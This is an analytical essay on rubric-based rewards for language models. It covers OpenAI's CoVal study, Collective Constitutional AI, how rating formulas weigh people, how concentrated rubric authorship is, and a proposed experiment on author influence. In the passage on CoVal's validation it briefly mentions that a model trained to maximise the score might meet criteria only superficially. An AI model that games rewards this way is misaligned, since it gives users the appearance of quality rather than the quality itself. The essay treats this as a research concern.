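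The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" or a request to be neutral while taking one side. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, averaging 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants per prompt.

OpenAI didn't show participants the criteria that others wrote, so each of those criteria was rated only by its author. If everyone who worked on a prompt saw the same six supplied criteria, at least nine of the average prompt's 15.4 criteria, or about 60%, have a single rating. CoVal therefore mostly doesn't record whether its many authors agree with each other's criteria.

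### What the participants saw first

Participants read four answers before writing any criteria. One criterion for the basic income question penalizes answers that hint that poorer people are lazy, which someone who had seen only the question might not think to include.

OpenAI also chose what participants read. The researchers based the synthetic prompts on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and chose parts that people could reasonably consider subjective. They then had a model describe different views of the ideal answer and write answers to fit those views. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied criteria may have anchored what participants wrote.

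All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same study.

### Adding up the ratings

OpenAI released two versions of the rubrics. The full set keeps every usable criterion, including those that contradict each other. An answer's score is the sum of the contributions of all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable score. Each contribution is:

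mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Multiplying the mean rating by the fourth root of the number of raters gives criteria with more raters only a little more weight. Suppose 16 people give a criterion that requires data a mean rating of 5. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 10 points. One participant adds a criterion that requires a short history of basic income and rates it 10. The fourth root of 1 is 1, so this criterion also contributes 10 points, and one person's strong view counts as much as the moderate view of 16. If the formula multiplied the mean by the number of raters instead, the first criterion would contribute 80 points and the second still 10.

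If 16 people give a third criterion, "takes one side", a mean rating of −3, it subtracts 6 points from any answer that meets it. The highest possible score is 20, for an answer that has the data and the history and takes no side. An answer with only the data scores 10/20 = 0.5, and one that has the data but takes a side scores 4/20 = 0.2.

Using the mean also hides disagreement. If eight people rate "takes one side" at +8 and eight rate it at −8, the mean is zero and the criterion has no effect, just as if nobody cared about it. The released data still includes the individual ratings, so other researchers can calculate separate scores for each group.

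### From thirteen criteria to four

The second version, the core set, has four criteria for about 95% of prompts and fewer for the rest. The researchers used language models, with human review, to reword every criterion as something an answer should do, merge equivalent ones, and keep the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. The remaining criteria count equally. The researchers settled disagreements using average ratings and a model's classification of which criteria match or conflict, whereas an adjudicator may settle them when physicians write a rubric together.

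In the published example on basic income, four of the full rubric's 13 criteria require data or examples from real programs. After merging, the core rubric has one such criterion. Merging stops an idea from counting four times because four people phrased it differently, but it also removes the evidence that four people thought of it.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes only exact duplicates, since repeated requests can be a sign of importance. Its "voices" are a single language model playing five roles, such as user and educator, so agreement among them means less than agreement among separate people. In CoVal, all participants read supplied criteria before writing, so some of the repetition may come from the criteria they read.

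Merging also changed what some criteria require. One participant wanted the answer to cover the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion", which seems to mean the answer's own conclusion. Another wanted arguments on both sides so that users could decide for themselves. The core criterion asks for thorough pros and cons "to let the user form their own conclusion". Merging therefore dropped the first participant's wish for a conclusion, along with a third criterion that allowed the answer to depart from neutrality if the evidence was overwhelming.

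Another core criterion requires the answer to discuss effects on the incentive to work, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives". The quoted clause appears to come from a criterion proposing a basic income that prevents starvation but doesn't cover all of a person's bills. The wording of that criterion suggests that a participant wrote it. If so, one person's policy idea is now part of one of four equal requirements. A strict judge could fail an otherwise good answer for omitting that idea.

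Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core set often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. In another example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" without saying what those beliefs are. One core criterion requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Another requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support both criteria, but it is hard to meet both in one answer, and a parent with traditional religious beliefs would not consider the affirmation neutral. GPT-5's chat version is marked as meeting the second criterion in the published results, although its answer mainly urges respect for others and leaves a blank for the family's own belief.

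Readers can find such problems because the criteria are written down. Someone who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes.

### Predicting people's choices

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new participants. They used 140 of the prompts. For each one, participants ranked three answers: the crowd's favorite from the first study, a version a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version it had rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

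When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for both versions of the rubrics and both groups of participants. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, for 75% of pairs with the full set and 76% with the core set, partly because individuals disagree with one another. If seven out of ten people prefer answer A, a higher score for A matches the crowd's ranking but only 70% of the individual preferences.

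The two versions put about 90% of pairs in the same order, so pruning seems to have done little harm on this test. But the test was easy because all three answers started from the crowd's favorite. Few of them are likely to have taken an unpopular side, and dropping a minority's criteria would matter most for answers that did. In the first study, where the answers deliberately represented different views, agreement with the crowd was only 0.61 for the full set and 0.58 for the core set, even though the same participants had supplied the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because they used different sets of answers.

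The CoVal paper presents CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warns that a model trained to maximize the score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. The validation shows that the criteria carry some information about people's preferences, but it doesn't show what training on them would do.

### An earlier attempt

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on principles from the public. They asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 statements.

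This project scored statements by their support in each of two groups, whereas CoVal's core set took those with the best average. Software sorted participants into the groups by how they voted, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. Suppose the larger group has 65% of the participants. If everyone in it and 65% of the smaller group accept a statement, that statement has 88% support overall but scores 1 × 0.65 = 0.65. A statement that 86% of each group accept has slightly less support overall but scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included.

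The scoring method lets a sizable minority block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is slightly inaccurate when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority can't get its own statement in if the majority rejects it, so the method favors statements that nobody minds much.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas, though the public's emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The models did about equally well on language and math, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, whereas CoVal at least records how much each person cared.

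In both projects the developer's researchers decided how much of the input to use. Huang and colleagues kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution had 95. OpenAI used the rankings and explanations from its study to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI says it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

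### Facts and priorities

Asking many people is a poor way to settle a question of fact. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. Fifteen people who don't know the dose is dangerous rate the criterion +8, and one pharmacist rates it −10. The mean is almost +7, so the criterion would reward the dangerous answer. Recruiting more people wouldn't help if they shared the misconception.

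CoVal's participants often seemed to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Under the core rubric on basic income, an answer should include evidence from academic studies. Under another, for a user who wants to adopt a Guatemalan child with forged documents, the answer must recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. These criteria are sensible, but they don't specify which studies are sound or what the law is. If nobody adds that information, the judge model has to decide whether the evidence is good.

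Specialists have a much smaller advantage in deciding what to prioritize. An economist may know how recipients of a basic income behaved in a trial, but has no special authority over whether a chatbot should give its own verdict on the policy. A physician can estimate the danger of delaying treatment, but the patient may know better how much reassurance they want along with the warning. On such questions, a thousand ratings are more direct evidence of what people care about than one specialist's weights, which mostly reflect that specialist's own priorities.

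Credentials don't always show who knows the facts. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom to write rubrics for images of objects such as guide canes. Someone who uses a cane every day can judge whether a picture of one is accurate and say how they want people like them to appear, so they contribute both knowledge and priorities.

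For some questions, the public may be able to identify the people with relevant experience. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what mattered to them in answering three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Values from women who had sought advice about an abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging would have lost these insights. Their method depends on other participants recognizing which values are wise, which is more plausible for personal advice than for choosing a drug dose.

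### Dividing the work

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, tried to separate people's goals from their predictions about which answers would achieve them. They argue that a person who ranks answers to a user in a health crisis may want the user to survive but be wrong about which answer would help. The ranking then mixes a goal that most people share with a prediction that may be false.

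Researchers asked about 600 Americans what chatbots should achieve or avoid in conversations about mental health. GPT-4 turned the widely supported statements into objectives, seven mental-health experts edited them, and the public voted on the edited versions. The experts then wrote rules for meeting the objectives, working partly from GPT-4's drafts. One objective is for the user to avoid impulsive actions, and a matching rule bars the model from giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner."

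For each rule and objective, the researchers took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. If five of seven experts expect it to help and one expects it to hurt, the score is (5 − 1)/7 = 0.57. A rule's weight in the reward is its average score across the objectives. On 65 answers, the rewards had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' direct ratings of how well the answers served the objectives.

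Between 96% and 98% of the public supported the final sets of objectives. Konya and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to agree on objectives than on policies. That is probably true. People can easily agree that users should feel reassured and have an accurate view of mental health, but it is harder to decide what to do when a rule helps with one objective and hurts the other.

The public had ranked the objectives, but the reward didn't use the ranking. Suppose the experts rate the project's rule against promising that a treatment will work at +0.8 for accuracy and −0.2 for reassurance. A plain average gives the rule a weight of 0.3. The weight would rise to 0.55 if the public considered accuracy three times as important as reassurance, and fall to 0.05 if it considered reassurance three times as important. Weighting the average by the public's priorities would give the public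 a say in the trade-off without asking it to predict how patients will react.

People would also need to see how putting one criterion first affects the others. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 335 people with experience of mental-health problems, 62.7% of whom ranked empathy first. Language models playing patients judged comparisons between the trained models. A model trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety, while a model trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. The survey doesn't show which of these two models the respondents would choose, so a developer would have to show them both sets of results and ask.

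A mixed design for rubrics could work similarly. Specialists would write and check the factual criteria, and a public panel would set the weights after seeing how different weights change the answers. Some factual criteria, such as one against a dangerous dose, should probably be vetoes that no weight can override. Somebody would still have to decide which criteria are factual. One of the basic income criteria requires the answer to treat reduced work incentives as a serious possibility. An economist could say how large the effect was in past trials, but deciding how large it must be to count as serious is partly a question of priority. Whoever sorts the criteria would decide whether the specialists or the panel answers that question.

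## Counting who decides and how early

Rubrics may or may not put influence over a model in fewer hands. For any one pipeline, the question is partly a matter of counting, and five figures are enough for a rough answer:

1. how many people made decisions that affect the reward
2. how many of them worked on each prompt
3. what share of the work each of them did
4. how many of the model's answers a single decision governs
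5. whether they had seen any answers when they decided (yes or no), and if so, which model's

It helps to work these out separately for raters, rubric authors and prompt writers, because a pipeline can have hundreds of prompt writers and only six rubric authors.

### Unequal shares

A head count misleads when a few people do most of the work. The effective number of authors corrects for this. To calculate it, square each author's share of the criteria, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

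effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If HealthBench's 262 physicians had each written the same number of criteria, the effective number would also be 262. Suppose instead that 20 of them wrote half the criteria. Each of the 20 would have a share of 2.5%, and their squared shares would add up to 0.0125. The other 242 would have about 0.2% each, which adds 0.001. One divided by 0.0135 is about 74, so the criteria would be as concentrated as if 74 physicians had divided the work equally.

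These shares are invented, and real ones for HealthBench are hard to find. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test in a UK government collection, shows sample criteria with text, points and tags, but nothing that identifies the author. The file of marks that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed has anonymous ID numbers for 186 physicians, but these physicians marked replies, and the numbers don't show who wrote which criteria. OpenAI could presumably release similar ID numbers for authors without naming anyone. Preference training has a similar gap. Most industrial work on it is closed, and Lambert lists who produces the data among its open questions.

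For some older datasets, the actual share written by individual contributors is available. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three collections of language problems written by paid workers. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, had 132 contributors, but five of them wrote about 70% of the questions. The effective number is therefore 10 or fewer, however evenly the other 127 divided the rest. By the same calculation, OpenBookQA's 84 contributors count as at most 12, and the 380 contributors to MNLI, a much larger collection, count as at most 67. If the work in rubric projects is divided as unevenly, 74 is an optimistic guess for HealthBench.

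Shares of the points would be a better measure than shares of the criteria, since one author may assign ten points to a criterion where another assigns two. An even better measure would be shares of the points on criteria where the model's rollouts score differently, because the other criteria don't affect the update.

### Raters and authors in published projects

Preference training has always relied on a small group of people. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues kept the team to about 40 contractors so that the researchers could communicate closely with them (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. With 33,000 prompts, each contractor would have made about 825 rankings if they divided the work equally.

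Anthropic's data was probably more concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep working with. Even if those 20 did equal amounts and a huge number of others did the rest, the effective number would be about 31. The 80% share may have changed later, since Anthropic also hired people through Upwork. If it had held for all roughly 162,000 comparisons, the 20 would have averaged about 6,500 each.

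HealthBench averages about 185 criteria per physician, including the consensus criteria. If consensus criteria are as common across HealthBench as in the part used for *Does the Citation Matter?*, about 160 of the 185 each apply to only one conversation.

The table compares these projects with four others. *ARISE-RL* (2026), a method for training AI agents, used rubrics written by six in-house colleagues, three of whom covered travel planning and three research and academic writing. Med Evidence Bench is the medical test whose criteria all cite their sources.

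| Project | People | Work they produced | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 raters | rankings for 33,000 prompts | at most about 40 |
| Anthropic's assistant | about 20 raters for 80% of the data | about 162,000 comparisons in total | at most about 31 |
| *ARISE-RL* | 6 authors | rubrics for two domains | at most 6 |
| Med Evidence Bench | 7 authors | 6,411 criteria | at most 7 |
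| *PRBench* | 182 authors | 19,356 criteria | at most 182 |
| HealthBench | 262 authors | 48,562 criteria | at most 262 |
| *Xpertbench* | over 1,000 prompt writers | 1,346 prompts | at least about 449 |

Switching to rubrics therefore does not necessarily reduce the total number of people involved, and can increase it several times over. The comparison is imperfect, because *PRBench*, HealthBench and *Xpertbench* are tests, while the two preference datasets trained real assistants. But commercial rubric projects also employ many people. Hundreds were writing in the Mercor channel that Katya joined, and another worker Dzieza interviewed had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. At that pace, nearly 300 people would need a year to fill an order for 50,000 rubrics.

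A developer that worries about concentration can limit each person's share. *Xpertbench* accepted at most three prompts from each expert, which sets a minimum for its effective number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts from each customer. Its 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts therefore had an effective number of at least 155 writers, about four times the number of raters.

*Xpertbench*'s limit applies to prompts, however. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft of each rubric, and then the prompt's writer or another expert revised it. If the author is whoever first decides what a rubric includes, the effective number of authors in *Xpertbench* is at most two. In a training run where a single model writes every rubric, the number is one. This seems to be a much larger reduction than any from replacing raters with physicians, although a language model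 learns what counts as a good answer from a great many people's writing.

### Averaging before and during training

The number of people per prompt hasn't fallen either. To save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and then chose between its two responses, so one person supplied both the prompt and the judgment. Rubrics often involve more people per prompt. For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed and edited the first expert's work before an independent expert checked the result.

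A reward model combines all the raters' choices, so if one rater has an odd dislike of bullet points, the others mostly outvote that rater. But a rubric applies its author's view, odd or not, to every rollout for its prompt.

There is some evidence that reward models do average in this way. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out, so most of what they had learned was common to both. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. They had only about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

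Defenders of rubrics can reply that the model being trained also averages, because every rubric affects the same set of parameters. Suppose 70% of physicians want an answer about a headache to begin with a warning and 30% want it to begin with reassurance, and nothing in the prompts shows which kind of physician was involved. On each of 100 headache prompts, a reward model trained on their comparisons would score the warning 0.85 higher, the difference that corresponds to a 70% preference in the Bradley–Terry model. Rubrics would reward the warning on 70 of those prompts and reassurance on 30. If each rubric has an equally strong effect, 30 on each side cancel out and 40 remain in favor of the warning. Either way, the trained model learns to begin with a warning.

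In this case the reply is right. It also weakens Chen and colleagues' objection in *GAPS* that HealthBench gives no reasons for its weights and so may apply different standards to different items. Such differences are a fault in a test, but if they are random, they partly cancel out in training.

A result from Surge AI, a data company that sells expert-written rubrics, gives the reply some support. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with experts' rubrics. After training, the model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new prompts from the same project. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests of following instructions written by other groups, which would be unlikely if it had learned only the quirks of the experts who wrote its rubrics. But most criteria for following instructions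 come from the user's request, so rubric writers have less room to differ over them than over how to calm a frightened patient.

The reply fails when the model can infer the author from the prompt. If the physicians who prefer reassurance are all neurologists, and they write all the migraine prompts, no other physicians' preferences offset theirs. The model learns to begin with reassurance for migraines and with a warning for other headaches. A reward model would learn the same thing if only neurologists had ranked the migraine answers, because its input also includes the prompt. The amount of averaging therefore depends partly on how the developer assigns people to prompts. InstructGPT's contractors were generalists who handled many kinds of requests, whereas specialists mostly work within their specialty.

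The effective number should therefore be calculated within each subject as well as overall. *PRBench*'s 182 experts wrote only on topics they knew, an average of about seven experts for each of the 25 topics. Its 1,100 prompts cover 114 countries and dependencies, fewer than ten each on average, so one or two people probably set the whole standard for many countries.

### Answers governed by one decision

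If each prompt gets 16 rollouts, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and training goes through the prompts three times, a physician's decision to give a criterion 10 points applies to 48 answers. In InstructGPT, one ranking influenced the answers to all 31,000 prompts, but only slightly, because it was one of about 33,000.

Earlier decisions affect many more answers. An average *ClinAlign* principle shaped the rubrics for about 3,250 questions, which at 16 rollouts per question would be 52,000 answers per pass. Gunjal and colleagues gave every "pitfall" criterion a weight of 0.9, and that choice applied to a set of about 20,000 medical prompts, or 320,000 answers per pass. By this measure, the researchers who choose the formula affect the most answers, and they rarely appear in counts of authors.

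The figure can also shrink during a run. *MetaRubric* starts each HealthBench conversation with the physicians' own criteria and points, then lets a model revise them during training. A physician's decision might apply to only the first few dozen answers.

### Authors' habits

Geva and colleagues tested whether a model picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training data. They added a label identifying each question's author, which evidently helped BERT, a small language model from 2018, predict the answers. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could have been chance.

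The model could also recognize some prolific authors from their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's five most productive authors and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for MNLI's authors.

The researchers then tested the model on questions by authors whose work was absent from its training data. For five groups of minor OpenBookQA authors, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. A low score might only mean that an author writes hard questions, so for the most prolific authors the researchers moved 10 to 30% of one author's test questions into the training data. If the questions were simply hard, this should have made little difference. It raised accuracy on the author's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but had little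 effect on MNLI.

MNLI had the highest effective number of authors, which fits the idea that spreading the work across more people reduces the problem. But it also had more than 400,000 examples, while the other two datasets had about 5,500 and 11,000, so dataset size may explain the difference.

These experiments don't carry over directly to rubrics. BERT's input included the text the authors had written, whereas a model in reinforcement learning usually isn't given the rubric and is influenced by it only through rewards. But the model is given the prompt, and on many projects the same person writes both. If a lawyer who always describes cases in a certain style also penalizes hedging, the model could learn to stop hedging on prompts written in that style. A developer could check for this by testing on work from authors whose writing was kept entirely out of training, as Geva and colleagues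 recommend. With three authors in each domain, as in *ARISE-RL*, holding out one would leave two to train on.

### Rules fixed in advance

Legal theorists have long compared decisions made in advance with decisions made afterward. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. With a rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, the legislature decides what is too fast before anyone drives, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that decision to a court afterward. Rules take more work to make and standards take more work to apply, so rules are better when the same situation comes up often.

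A criterion that requires a certain dose is a rule in this sense, and one that requires "appropriate urgency" is closer to a standard. Kaplow's argument about cost also applies. Suppose a physician charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to write a rubric, or six minutes to mark one answer by hand. The rubric costs $200, as much as marking 20 answers. If training produces 48 answers to the prompt, marking them all would cost $480, compared with the price of the rubric plus the cost of the judge model. But this explains only why developers don't have people mark every answer, because a reward model also spreads the cost of each human decision over many answers.

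The comparison is weaker when it comes to guiding behavior. Drivers can read the speed limit and slow down, which is much of the point of having a rule, but a model in training usually can't read the rubric.

The contrast with rubrics is also weaker on timing, because preference training fixed its reward in advance too. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers from earlier versions of the model, mostly from before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on those rankings, rather than a person, scored the new answers. Anthropic kept its raters closer to the current model by retraining roughly every week for about five weeks, but a reward model still scored the answers during each round.

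Rubric authors have often seen models' answers. At Surge AI, they read several models' responses to a prompt before writing any criteria, to work out what the user wanted. They then tested each criterion on the judge. One author required a poem to avoid alliteration, but the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the author narrowed the criterion to repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. Authors who have to make a model fail must also read its answers, and CoVal's participants ranked four answers before writing criteria.

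Both raters and rubric authors therefore usually decide after reading some answers and before the model writes the answers that are rewarded in training. They differ more in what they decide than in when they decide it. Raters judge particular answers, and a reward model generalizes from many of those judgments. Rubric authors write general criteria, which a judge model applies to particular answers.

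### From caseworkers to system designers

Public administration offers another comparison. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how software took over decisions about individual cases at Dutch agencies such as those handling student grants and traffic fines. Discretion passed from the officials who had decided those cases to the people who designed the software and turned the law into code.

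Raters resemble the caseworkers. The developer's researchers resemble the designers more closely than rubric authors do, because they choose the formula, the judge and the brief that the authors work from. A designer's choices apply to every applicant, while a rubric author writes separate rules for each case without seeing the others.

Researchers already decided much of what language models were rewarded for before rubrics. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all those on large language models used crowdworkers. In at least 13, though, the researchers did part of the work themselves, such as writing starter questions or a constitution. Kirk and colleagues add that researchers can influence feedback through the guidelines they write for raters. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, acknowledged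 that InstructGPT was aligned partly to their own preferences as researchers.

Rubrics also leave more discretion in applying the rules than the Dutch systems do. Software that calculates a fine from a recorded speed has none, but a judge model has plenty when it decides whether an answer "conveys urgency." Some of the discretion that raters lost has moved to the rubric's authors and developers, and some to the judge model, which now does the work of a caseworker. Unlike a driver who has been fined, a user usually has nobody to appeal to about a reward.

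### The missing experiment

None of the five figures shows how much a trained model depends on who wrote its rubrics. To measure that, researchers would have several authors independently write rubrics for the same prompts, then train a separate model on each author's set. No published study seems to have done this.

Suppose six physicians each write rubrics for the same 500 prompts, with the same brief and without seeing one another's work. Researchers train a model on each set, using the same judge and formula. They also repeat each run with a different random seed, the number that determines chance events in training, because two runs on identical rubrics will produce somewhat different models. *MetaRubric* used one seed for each configuration, so its results don't show how much such runs vary. Other physicians then compare the models' answers to new questions. If models trained on different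 physicians' rubrics differ no more than models trained repeatedly on the same rubrics, the choice of author hardly matters for questions of this kind.

Training two more models would test the reply about averaging. The first would use a rubric from a randomly chosen physician for each prompt. The second would use one physician's rubrics for all headache prompts, another's for all chest pain prompts, and so on. If the second model's answers on each subject reflected that physician's personal preferences and the first model's did not, developers would have a good reason to mix authors within each subject.

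The experiment needs 3,000 rubrics. If each takes an hour to write, at $100 an hour, they would cost $300,000, which is very little compared with the billions developers spend on training data each year.

Parts of this experiment already exist. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same visits, but the rubrics were used to rank notes, not to train models. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's answers, but the same 23 criteria apply to every question. An inexpensive first version of the experiment could use a language model to turn each expert's answers into a separate set of rubrics. This would probably understate the differences between experts, because the same model would decide which parts of every answer became requirements.
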